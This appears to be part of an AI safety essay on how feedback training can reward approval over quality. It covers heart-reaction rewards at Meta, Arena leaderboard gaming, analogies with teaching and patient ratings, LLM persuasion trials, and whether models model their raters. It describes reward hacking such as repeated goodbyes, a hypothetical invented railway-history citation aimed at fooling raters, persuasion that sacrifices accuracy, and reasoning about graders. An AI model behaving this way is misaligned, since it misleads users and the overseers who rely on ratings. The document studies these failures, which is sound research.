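
### Training on heart reactions

Researchers at Meta isolated the effect of a reward from users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that differed only in how much weight they gave to "love" reactions, the hearts that people can leave on a response from Meta's chatbot. People do this for about one response in a thousand. A reward model learned to predict the hearts from a million examples, and the researchers combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They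 then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 responses | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments, so the increase in user approval came with a drop in predicted expert approval. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the violation rate rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions trained on heart reactions.

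The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Some users may have wanted a warmer chatbot, and if so, the extra hearts reflect an improvement. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so training did little to favor true answers over equally pleasant false ones. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users tend not to react well to them.

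Training on users' real reactions can reward the wrong behavior. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The heart probably reflects the conversation that came before the farewell, but the reward model learned to reward the farewell itself. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

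Ending conversations early could even raise the rate of hearts without pleasing anyone more, because the rate is per response. If users leave one heart in every 100 conversations, and the average conversation shrinks from ten responses to eight, the rate rises by 25%. A model could get this increase just by habitually saying goodbye to everyone.

Han and colleagues limited the problem mainly by lowering the weight. With a weight of 0.1, they saw no repetitive goodbyes, and the rate of hearts still rose by 9.7%. They suggest that rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high would work better.

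### Leaderboards decided by votes

Developers also compete for users' approval on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its visitors' votes. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there with an "experimental chat version" that gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version fell to fifth when the site adjusted for features such as length and formatting. The standard version later ranked 32nd. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized for human preference.

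The Decoder cautions that differences in score between models are often marginal, so the fall to 32nd place may exaggerate the gap in score between the two versions. The versions may also have differed in more than style, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argue that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. When they entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

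Arena replied that this difference was within the expected statistical noise and that every developer could test multiple versions. By its analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. On the Elo scale used in Arena's reply, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of the votes. Arena also said the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Under its September 2025 policy, a model tested privately before release gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version.

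Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a bias that voters share, such as a liking for emoji. The Decoder reports that the site's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences." Whether they are right depends on how well those preferences match the quality of the answers.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* examined some of these preferences by adjusting the rankings for emoji and emotional tone as well as style. xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick both dropped, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Voters therefore seem to reward tone, but the adjustment doesn't show whether a warm tone distracted them from a worse answer or was part of what they wanted.

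Training on data from the site can also raise a model's score on similar prompts. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data, then had GPT-4o, rather than people, compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of Arena prompts. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when none of its training data came from the site and 49.9% when 70% did. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the model became more appealing to GPT-4o without becoming more knowledgeable. Practice on similar prompts could explain the gain even if the model learned nothing about voters' mistakes.

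## Student evaluations and patient satisfaction as feedback

Universities and hospitals relied on approval ratings long before AI developers did. Students rate each professor near the end of a course, and patients answer surveys about their care. These raters usually know less than the person they are rating, and they often do so before they can see the results of the teaching or treatment. Many universities consult these ratings when they hire and promote, and *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* notes that the US government pays hospitals more for higher patient scores.

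Cotra compared her imaginary model to a student who knows a professor's biases. In student evaluations the roles are reversed, and students grade the professor. Professors and doctors deal with their raters in person and presumably know a good deal about what pleases them, so they meet the main conditions of her argument. If their ratings differ from their results, the remaining question is whether their understanding of the raters contributed to the difference.

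### Ratings and later performance

The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random, so good students can't seek out good teachers. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. It concentrates on introductory calculus, where every section had the same syllabus and exam. The professors marked the exam jointly, each taking one question for all the students, and they set no quizzes or assignments of their own. A lenient professor therefore had almost no way to raise the scores of their own class. All the students then had to take courses that built on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics.

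Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect on scores in calculus and on the same students' scores in later courses. In both cases, a professor one standard deviation above average raised scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. The professors' ratings correlated at 0.36 with their effect on calculus scores, but at −0.31 with their effect on later scores. The professor with the lowest effect on later scores had the sixth-best ratings.

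The negative correlation is less certain than the positive one. It appeared for all six rating questions reported, but three of these results were significant only at the 10% level. In a 2008 version of the study that covered all subjects, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is a weaker claim than saying that highly rated professors do harm.

A second study, at Bocconi University in Milan, makes the result more credible. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) followed students who entered in 1998, whom the university randomly assigned to a class for each compulsory course. They measured a teacher's effectiveness by the students' grades in other compulsory courses, mostly later ones. A teacher one standard deviation more effective than another got ratings about half a standard deviation lower,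 enough to move a teacher from the median to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the course's own exam got higher ratings.

Braga and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. A teacher spends a share $\mu$ of the course on real teaching and the rest on preparing students for the exam. A student who makes an effort $e$ gets a grade $x$ and a level of satisfaction $U$:

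$$x = \mu\,h(e) + (1-\mu)\,\bar{x}, \qquad U = x - \frac{e^2}{2\eta}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the grade every student gets from exam preparation without any effort, $h(e)$ is what effort $e$ earns under real teaching, and $\eta$ is the student's ability. Students rate the teacher by how satisfied they are.

Suppose that $\bar{x}$ is 6 and $h(e) = e$. If a teacher only drills students for the exam, each student gets a grade of 6 and has a satisfaction of 6. With a teacher who does only real teaching, a student of ability 10 does best by making an effort of 10. The student's grade is then 10, but the effort lowers satisfaction from 10 to 5. This student gets a better grade from the better teacher but rates that teacher lower. A student of ability 14 has a satisfaction of 7 with the better teacher, and so prefers that teacher.

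The data fit this model in two respects. Ratings agreed better with teachers' estimated effectiveness in classes with more high-scoring students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests that they were reporting how they felt. If so, teachers could raise their ratings by asking for less work.

### Lenient grading

Generous grading is the tactic people usually suspect teachers of using to get better ratings. Braga and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Krautmann and Sander, which found that teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings even when their students had learned the same amount. They add that several other studies confirm this, and that many people consider it a main cause of grade inflation.

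Lenient marking can't explain the Air Force result, because the professors shared the marking. At Bocconi most teachers marked their own students' exams, but the students filled in their evaluations before they sat the exam, so a teacher could have gained only from a reputation for generous marking. Student approval therefore seems to diverge from learning even where teachers can't raise it by giving higher grades. Carrell and West mention teaching to the test as one possibility, since the academy's professors saw the exam in advance, but they write that they "can only speculate" about the mechanism.

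### The average relationship

Both of these studies come from a single institution. A much larger body of research compares sections of the same course that have different instructors but a common final exam, to see whether sections that rate their instructors higher also score higher on the exam. Cohen's 1981 review reported an average correlation of 0.43, and universities have cited it ever since as evidence that students recognize good teaching.

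Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 such comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.23. Many of them involved fewer than ten sections, and the smallest studies tended to report the highest correlations, probably because journals prefer statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.12. In the 34 comparisons that adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected average was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. The three largest comparisons, with 85 to 190 sections each, had correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09.

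Finding no correlation between ratings and learning is different from finding a negative one. If the two are unrelated, a university that rewards high ratings will promote the wrong people about as often as the right ones, but students will learn less only if pleasing them takes time away from teaching them. Uttl and colleagues also measured learning by exams in the same course. At the Air Force Academy, ratings looked informative when compared with scores on that kind of exam, in calculus, but misleading when compared with performance in later courses.

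### The feeling of learning

Teachers differ in many ways at once, so these studies can't isolate what students misjudge. Experiments that change only the teaching method come closer. In 2019 Deslauriers and colleagues compared lectures with active learning, in which students work on problems during class. The students learned more from the active classes but felt they had learned less.

Other studies suggest that this error is real but not universal. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The study compared existing classes, and these answers measure only how much students felt they had learned. In *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format*, a controlled study of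 medical residents (doctors in training), those in active sessions scored 11 percentage points higher on an immediate test than those who heard lectures, but did not feel they had gained more on individual topics. The lecture groups were very small, with only four or five people taking some of the tests.

In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, students felt they had learned *more* in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people who have finished a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning, though the subject matter could also explain the difference. If they are right about experience, the result fits the Bocconi finding that classes with more able students gave more accurate ratings. A teacher who wanted high ratings would then benefit from knowing how experienced the students were,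 because beginners might prefer lectures while advanced students would prefer the method that teaches them more.

### Patients

The equivalent worry in medicine is that patients like doctors who give them what they ask for, such as antibiotics for a cold or opioids for long-term pain. A doctor who rightly refuses may get a worse rating.

The best-known evidence for concern is a 2012 study by Fenton and colleagues. *Elements of patient satisfaction* reports that more satisfied patients in the study made fewer emergency department visits over a year, but that the most satisfied were more likely to be admitted to hospital, cost more to treat, spent more on prescription drugs and were more likely to die.

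Fenton and colleagues did not assign patients to doctors at random, so their results don't show that pleasing patients harms them. Illness could produce the same pattern. Someone with advanced cancer may see a doctor every week, come to trust him, need expensive treatment and die within the year, even if the doctor did nothing wrong. The higher spending on prescriptions also doesn't show whether patients needed the drugs.

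General ill health is not enough to explain the deaths, however. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* analyzed a US survey of 10,157 adults and found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied, which by itself should make satisfied patients less likely to die. People whose care cost more were also more satisfied. Illness could explain the deaths only in a narrower way, for example if the patients closest to death got unusual amounts of attention and appreciated it.

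Most of the other evidence supports patients' judgment. A 2013 review by Doyle and colleagues found that good patient experience was mostly associated with better care. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites a finding by Boulding and colleagues that patients who were satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. The perioperative primer describes a study by Tsai and colleagues of major operations, such as heart bypasses and hip replacements. The study found that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid an average of $2,698 less per operation at hospitals that patients rated more highly, mainly because patients there needed less care after they left.

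These results are also only correlations, and a well-run hospital may both please its patients and avoid complications. But they make sense if patients judge some things well and others poorly. Patients can tell whether a nurse explained how to look after a wound, and a clear explanation may prevent a readmission, but they usually can't tell whether a prescription was necessary. The case that approval is a poor guide to results is therefore much weaker in medicine than in teaching, and it probably holds only for particular decisions.

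### Three routes to approval

Suppose a department's ratings go up over ten years while its students do worse in later courses. The professors may have deliberately dropped the difficult proofs because they knew students resent them. Or each professor may have happened to try an easier week, found the class friendlier, and carried on that way without much thought. Or the department may have selected teachers who happen to please students, by promoting easygoing ones and losing demanding ones.

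Selection can raise a department's average rating without changing how anyone teaches. Suppose a department has 40 easygoing teachers whose ratings average 4.5 and 60 demanding ones whose ratings average 3.5, for an overall average of 3.9. If it replaces 30 of the demanding teachers with easygoing ones, the average rises to 4.2.

The studies above mostly can't tell these routes apart. Random assignment of students shows what effect a teacher has but not why the teacher teaches that way. Braga and colleagues assume in their model that each teacher's style is fixed, so a university could affect teaching only through the people it hires and promotes. They point out that teachers might instead choose how much to teach to the test, but their data include too little about teachers for a more complicated model to be useful. The link between grades and ratings is also ambiguous, because a generous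 grader may be trying to win approval or may just be generous. The experiments on active learning set the teaching method by design, so they identify an error that a teacher could exploit but can't show that any teacher does.

In the Air Force data, professors with more than three years' experience raised calculus scores less and later performance more than their junior colleagues did, by roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations of the professors' effects. If professors gradually learned to please students, whether by habit or by understanding them better, one would expect the experienced ones to show more of the pattern that students reward, but they showed less. A professor's effects also varied little from year to year, which suggests a stable style. These findings favor fixed differences between people over adaptation, but only weakly. The junior teachers were typically young officers with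 master's degrees, so they differed from senior staff in more than experience, and senior staff may have had less reason to worry about their ratings.

A better test would follow the same teachers through a change in the rules. If a university announced that ratings would count toward promotion, teachers who deliberately cater to students should change their teaching at once, before any new ratings came in, and change back if the university dropped the rule. Habits should change slowly, as each teacher experienced the results, and should persist for a while after the rule ended. Selection would change the average only as teachers joined and left. None of these studies has such a design, so they support the claim that approval can diverge from learning but don't show that teachers' knowledge of their students is the reason.

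### How far the comparison with models holds

Student evaluations closely parallel rater feedback in two ways. Students share a bias against effort, just as raters share a liking for agreement, and collecting more evaluations won't remove it. Selecting teachers by their evaluations resembles feedback training, because it favors whatever wins approval, regardless of the reason.

Teachers and doctors have other reasons to do good work, though. Most care about their students or patients, and they answer to colleagues who can recognize bad work. A doctor who prescribes opioids on request can lose their license. Research universities often promote professors more for their publications than for their teaching. A model may start feedback training with helpful habits, but the training rewards only what the grader scores.

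The optimization pressure is also far weaker. A university that kept only the better-rated half of its professors would shift the distribution of teaching by a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.7. It would have to keep only the top 2% to reach a divergence of 4, where the gold score peaked in the earlier best-of-$n$ example.

If a university kept only the better-rated half of its professors, their average rating would rise by about 0.8 standard deviations. With the Air Force correlation of −0.31, their average effect on later performance would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation. One standard deviation of that effect changes student performance by only 0.05 standard deviations, so each student's performance would fall by about 0.01 standard deviations. Even if good teaching does lower ratings, a university could use them for years without anyone noticing the harm.

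Individual teachers get very little feedback. The average professor in the Air Force data taught about seven sections and so received about seven sets of ratings, while InstructGPT's raters compared outputs for 33,000 prompts. A teacher can't learn much by trial and error from seven sets of ratings, so one who adapts to students probably has to rely on understanding them. A model gets enough feedback to learn the same behavior without understanding its raters.

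## What models know about persuading people before feedback training

A language model starts feedback training with whatever it learned about people in pretraining. It has plenty to learn from, because the web is full of advertisements, political speeches, psychology textbooks and explanations of why people once believed something false.

Before feedback training, a model could learn three different things about persuasion. It may know facts about human bias, for instance that readers rarely look up citations. It may be able to predict a particular person's judgment, such as whether this reader will believe this citation. And it may have the skill to write a citation that readers believe. People can have any one of these without the others. For example, a psychologist who studies persuasion may be bad at selling.

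A habit of pleasing raters requires only skill at persuasion, while explicit rater modeling also requires accurate predictions about the raters. In the history example, the model gained from bluffing only if it could tell careless raters from careful ones.

### Forecasting groups and individuals

Language models are good at predicting people's average responses. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. The correlation stayed high for studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering published results.

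*Nature* has since published the study. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, GPT-4 overestimated the effects about twofold, as human forecasters also do, and was much less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics. Its method did worse on experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

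In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could predict the results of one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, about the same as the combined forecasts of 119 human experts (0.87), while GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.07. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback too, so such training evidently isn't enough to produce this ability.

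Models are worse at reproducing effects that depend on who the person is. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) describes running 156 psychology and management experiments on models instead of people, using the original materials. For an earlier set of 154, *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A confident tone raising approval on average would be a main effect, while its raising approval among beginners but not experts would be an interaction. A model needs to know about interactions to decide whom to bluff.

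Background details about a person also do little to help models predict that person's responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability various models gave to each response a person made. Adding the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers changed the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations, sometimes for the worse. But the transcripts also contained the person's earlier responses, which may already have provided much of the same information.

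In September 2026, Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", models meant to imitate particular people, don't yet replicate those people's views. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reported more favorable results. General-purpose frontier models were relatively strong at predicting individuals, while models specialized in human behavior did well at matching the spread of responses across a population.

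None of these studies asked a model whether a rater would notice a mistake in the model's answer. The closest parallel is InstructGPT's reward models, which predicted raters' choices only after training on a large set of comparisons.

### Prediction before and after tuning

Most of these forecasts came from GPT-4 after its feedback training, so they don't show when it acquired the ability. Binz and colleagues also compared pretrained models in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions developers had tuned further. The pretrained version predicted people's responses better in almost every case, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations over instruction-tuned models and 0.14 over reasoning models. The gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although newer pretrained models predicted better than older ones.

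Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found the same in games that last several rounds. They used 120 pairs of pretrained and tuned models to predict 10,050 decisions by real people. One game resembles a rater's situation. In each of 20 rounds, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends a message about it to a buyer, who decides whether to believe the message and buy. The seller profits from every sale, even if the product is bad. The pretrained model predicted the buyers' decisions better than the tuned one in 32 of 36 comparisons, and across all the games it predicted better in 213 of 235. In bargaining and negotiation, it still predicted better when the researchers told both models to predict what a human would do.

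Tuned models did better on one-shot games, on choices between lotteries and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that tuning makes a model expect people to behave as they are supposed to. If so, tuning might also make a model worse at predicting when a rater will approve a bad answer, since raters aren't supposed to do that. Binz and colleagues similarly suggest that pretrained models capture human biases that reasoning training then overwrites, though they didn't test this directly.

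Both comparisons combine instruction tuning with feedback training, so they can't show which one causes the damage. Further training doesn't have to make predictions worse. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2.9 million individual responses. Its predictions for new studies then came 26% closer to the real distributions of responses. Pretraining therefore gives a model some ability to predict people, which further training can improve. Ordinary feedback training rewards better predictions only where they help the model win approval.

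### Trials of persuasion

Changing someone's mind with text is a different skill from predicting what they will think. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that messages written by openly available models shifted readers' attitudes.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a model persuasive in a much larger trial. In the trial, 76,977 people in the UK talked by text with one of 19 models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. People's agreement with that position shifted by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

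Some of these models were base policies, which had gone through pretraining and supervised tuning on 100,000 ordinary conversations but no feedback training. Even a small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, moved people by about 6 points. Among models tuned this way, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.8 points. So a base policy can already persuade people when told to, and more pretraining makes it more persuasive. The trial didn't include raw pretrained models, so some of the skill could come from the supervised conversations.

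Later training can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart, about twice what the researchers would expect from a tenfold increase in compute.

Information about the listener made little difference to how persuasive models were. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and also trained models on these along with demographic and political details. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a study of 900 people, found that GPT-4 with personal information beat human opponents in 64.4% of the debates that were not ties. That figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't show how much the personal information contributed.

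These results are some evidence that explicitly modeling raters doesn't help a model very much, at least in conversations about politics. Bluffing might be different, because knowing whether a rater will check a citation could be more useful than knowing the rater's age or party.

### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. Across four experiments they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the elite debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. On political attitudes, the models beat every group:

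| Human persuaders | Number of people | Models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the model | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

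The models' advantage in changing political attitudes seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups and models that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

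Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop wouldn't matter in feedback training, because a rater scores the answer within minutes and the reward reflects the full effect.

### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 trial, methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Telling models to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. But with this strategy, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions was also less accurate, by 12.5 points.

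The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. A model that makes more claims may run out of true ones. In that case, rewarding persuasion could make a model less truthful even though false claims earned no more reward than true ones.

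In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Raters who were equally poor at noticing false claims would let a model benefit from making many claims without penalizing it for the false ones, even if the model didn't know about this weakness. But these participants were giving their opinions on policies and had no particular reason to look for errors, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts.

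Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Training open models on conversations that had persuaded people raised the share of their claims that were accurate by almost 5 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Some models in the 2026 experiments were also more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

### What training can reinforce

In all their trials, Hackenburg's two teams instructed the models to persuade. The trials show what models can do when asked to persuade, whereas ordinary feedback training rewards their responses to requests for help with things like an essay or a bug.

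One experiment in the 2025 trial comes closer to showing how feedback could bring out the skill. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, an open model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Selection didn't change the model's parameters, so the more persuasive replies must already have been among its drafts. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

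Training can reinforce a base policy's persuasive skill immediately because the skill already shows in its outputs, while a behavior that the base policy never produces would first have to appear during training. Facts about bias and predictions about raters affect the reward only if the model uses them to choose what to write. Training can strengthen the habit of thinking about raters, much as Turner concedes it can strengthen thoughts about reward, but only if the model sometimes thinks about them. The persuasion trials can't show how often a base policy thinks about its listener unprompted, because the instruction to persuade gave every model a reason to think about the listener.

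## Rater-pleasing habits and explicit models of the rater

A model may persuade people without reasoning about them. Suppose someone asks when a small town's railway station opened, and the model lacks the answer. It responds that the station opened in 1871 and cites page 212 of a local history that doesn't exist. The rater approves the response without looking for the book. The model could have produced this response by habit or by reasoning about the rater.

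### One wrong answer by two routes

If it was a habit, it probably began by chance. Early in feedback training, the model answered questions like this one in various ways, and raters preferred the answers that gave an exact year and a page number. The policy gradient made both more likely after questions about obscure dates. By the end of training, the form of the question was enough to make the model give a year and a citation. To do this, the model needs to represent stations, years and what citations look like, but it doesn't need to represent anything about who will read the answer.

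If it was explicit rater modeling, the model represented that it didn't know the date and that the rater had a few minutes per answer and no way to search a county archive. On this account, it invented a citation to a page in an obscure book because it predicted that the rater would trust a page number and couldn't check the book. If it had expected the rater to check, it would have admitted that it didn't know the date.

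In symbols, a habit is a function of the prompt alone, while a rater model also uses a belief $b$ about the rater:

$$y = h(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = \arg\max_{y}\; \hat{P}(\text{approve} \mid x, y, b)$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the model's own estimate of the chance of approval. The model needn't put any of this into words, since a network can do some reasoning in its internal activations.

A habit can still depend on cues. For example, a model might learn to bluff only after short questions. Responding to a cue that training has paired with reward is therefore weak evidence that a model has an internal representation of any rater.

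### Where the predictions differ

The two routes lead to different behavior when the model learns something new about the rater and no reward has yet followed from it:

| Change | Habit | Explicit rater modeling |
|---|---|---|
| A local historian, who knows every book about the town, takes over the rating | The model keeps inventing books until low ratings retrain it | The model stops at once, if it knows who the new rater is |
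| A new rubric gives credit for admitting uncertainty | The model still gives a year and a citation | The model admits that it doesn't know |
| Nobody will score the answer | The model still gives a year and a citation | The model has no approval to gain, so its answer depends on its other aims |
| The model reads that raters trust answers that mention a museum, but has never earned reward for mentioning one | Nothing changes | The model starts to mention museums |

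Each test can mislead. A model given a new rubric in its prompt may follow it as an instruction, as it would a request to write in French. A model told that nobody is watching may not believe it. A model with a mistaken or outdated picture of its raters will look as if it is acting from habit.

The museum test is the hardest for a model to pass by habit, because past rewards can't have taught it to mention museums. *Contrastive* experiments, which give two copies of a model opposite beliefs, build on the same idea. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses them to measure how much a model's beliefs about its grader influence its behavior.

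A single model can also combine the two routes. The confident tone of the railway answer may be a habit, while the choice of an untraceable book may come from a prediction about the rater. Reasoning can also turn into habit. If a model repeatedly works out that raters won't check a page number, training can strengthen a shortcut that goes straight from the question to the citation. Suppose a model invents sources for 60% of the questions it can't answer, but for only 45% when it believes that raters check the sources. Its beliefs about raters cause the 15-point drop. The remaining 45% may be habit, or the model may expect some of its inventions to pass a check.

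If both routes produce the same outputs, training records can't be used to tell them apart, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Which route training strengthens then depends on what the model was already inclined to do. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "underspecification of model cognition" and treats it as a special case of a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine its final solution.

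### When training favors reasoning about the grader

Cotra conjectured that a varied set of tasks would favor working out afresh what each one rewards. The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* turns a similar idea into a toy mathematical model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward, which it calls reward-seeking, and those that don't. The expected reward on a task is

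$$R = p\,S + (1-p)\,L$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, $S$ is their average reward, and $L$ is the average reward of the rest. The essay calls $L$ the "local skill", because it comes from heuristics that may work on one task and not carry over to others.

Attempts that reason about reward and attempts that follow a local heuristic both improve with practice, and either can eventually earn full reward, so the outcome depends on which improves first. On a single task, reasoning about reward can become the more common approach if it starts with a higher score or improves much faster. But it is rare at the start and so gets little practice, and the local heuristic may score just as well before reasoning about reward becomes common.

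Training on more tasks changes the outcome if reasoning about reward transfers between tasks and local skills don't. Suppose, as an invented example, that on one task the model reasons about the grader in one attempt in 1,000, and this earns 0.4 more reward than its habit does. By the gradient formula given earlier for rare exploits, with a learning rate of 1, each update lowers the odds against such reasoning by only about 0.4. If the habit earns just as much reward after 100 updates, the odds have fallen from about 1,000 to 1 to about 960 to 1.

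With 25 kinds of task, the model has to learn 25 separate habits, while every task strengthens the same reasoning about the grader. The 2,500 updates lower the odds against that reasoning by about 1,000, which is enough to make it common. If the reasoning starts out in one attempt in 10,000, it needs about 250 kinds of task to become common.

In the essay's simulations, too, the rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be before it takes over. The variety required, plotted against the reasoning's initial frequency on logarithmic scales, is roughly a straight line. The pattern also held when tasks differed in difficulty and similarity, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

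The essay says its assumptions may be unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve the attempts that do involve such thinking. Dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win. One commenter points out that the model favors reward-seeking by leaving out the effort of reasoning about reward. If such reasoning mostly adds effort on top of an ordinary skill, training might just improve the skill.

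The commenter also points out that arithmetic transfers widely too, though it isn't reward-seeking, and this point matters more for human raters. The same mathematics would favor any strategy that helps across many tasks, including a habit such as sounding sure. Varied tasks should therefore favor explicit rater modeling mainly where raters' errors also vary.

Nobody has yet checked the toy model against real training. The essay proposes testing it with small language models. Researchers would set the starting rate of reward-seeking and its advantage on each task, then measure how much each skill transfers.

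### Reasoning about graders in OpenAI's o3

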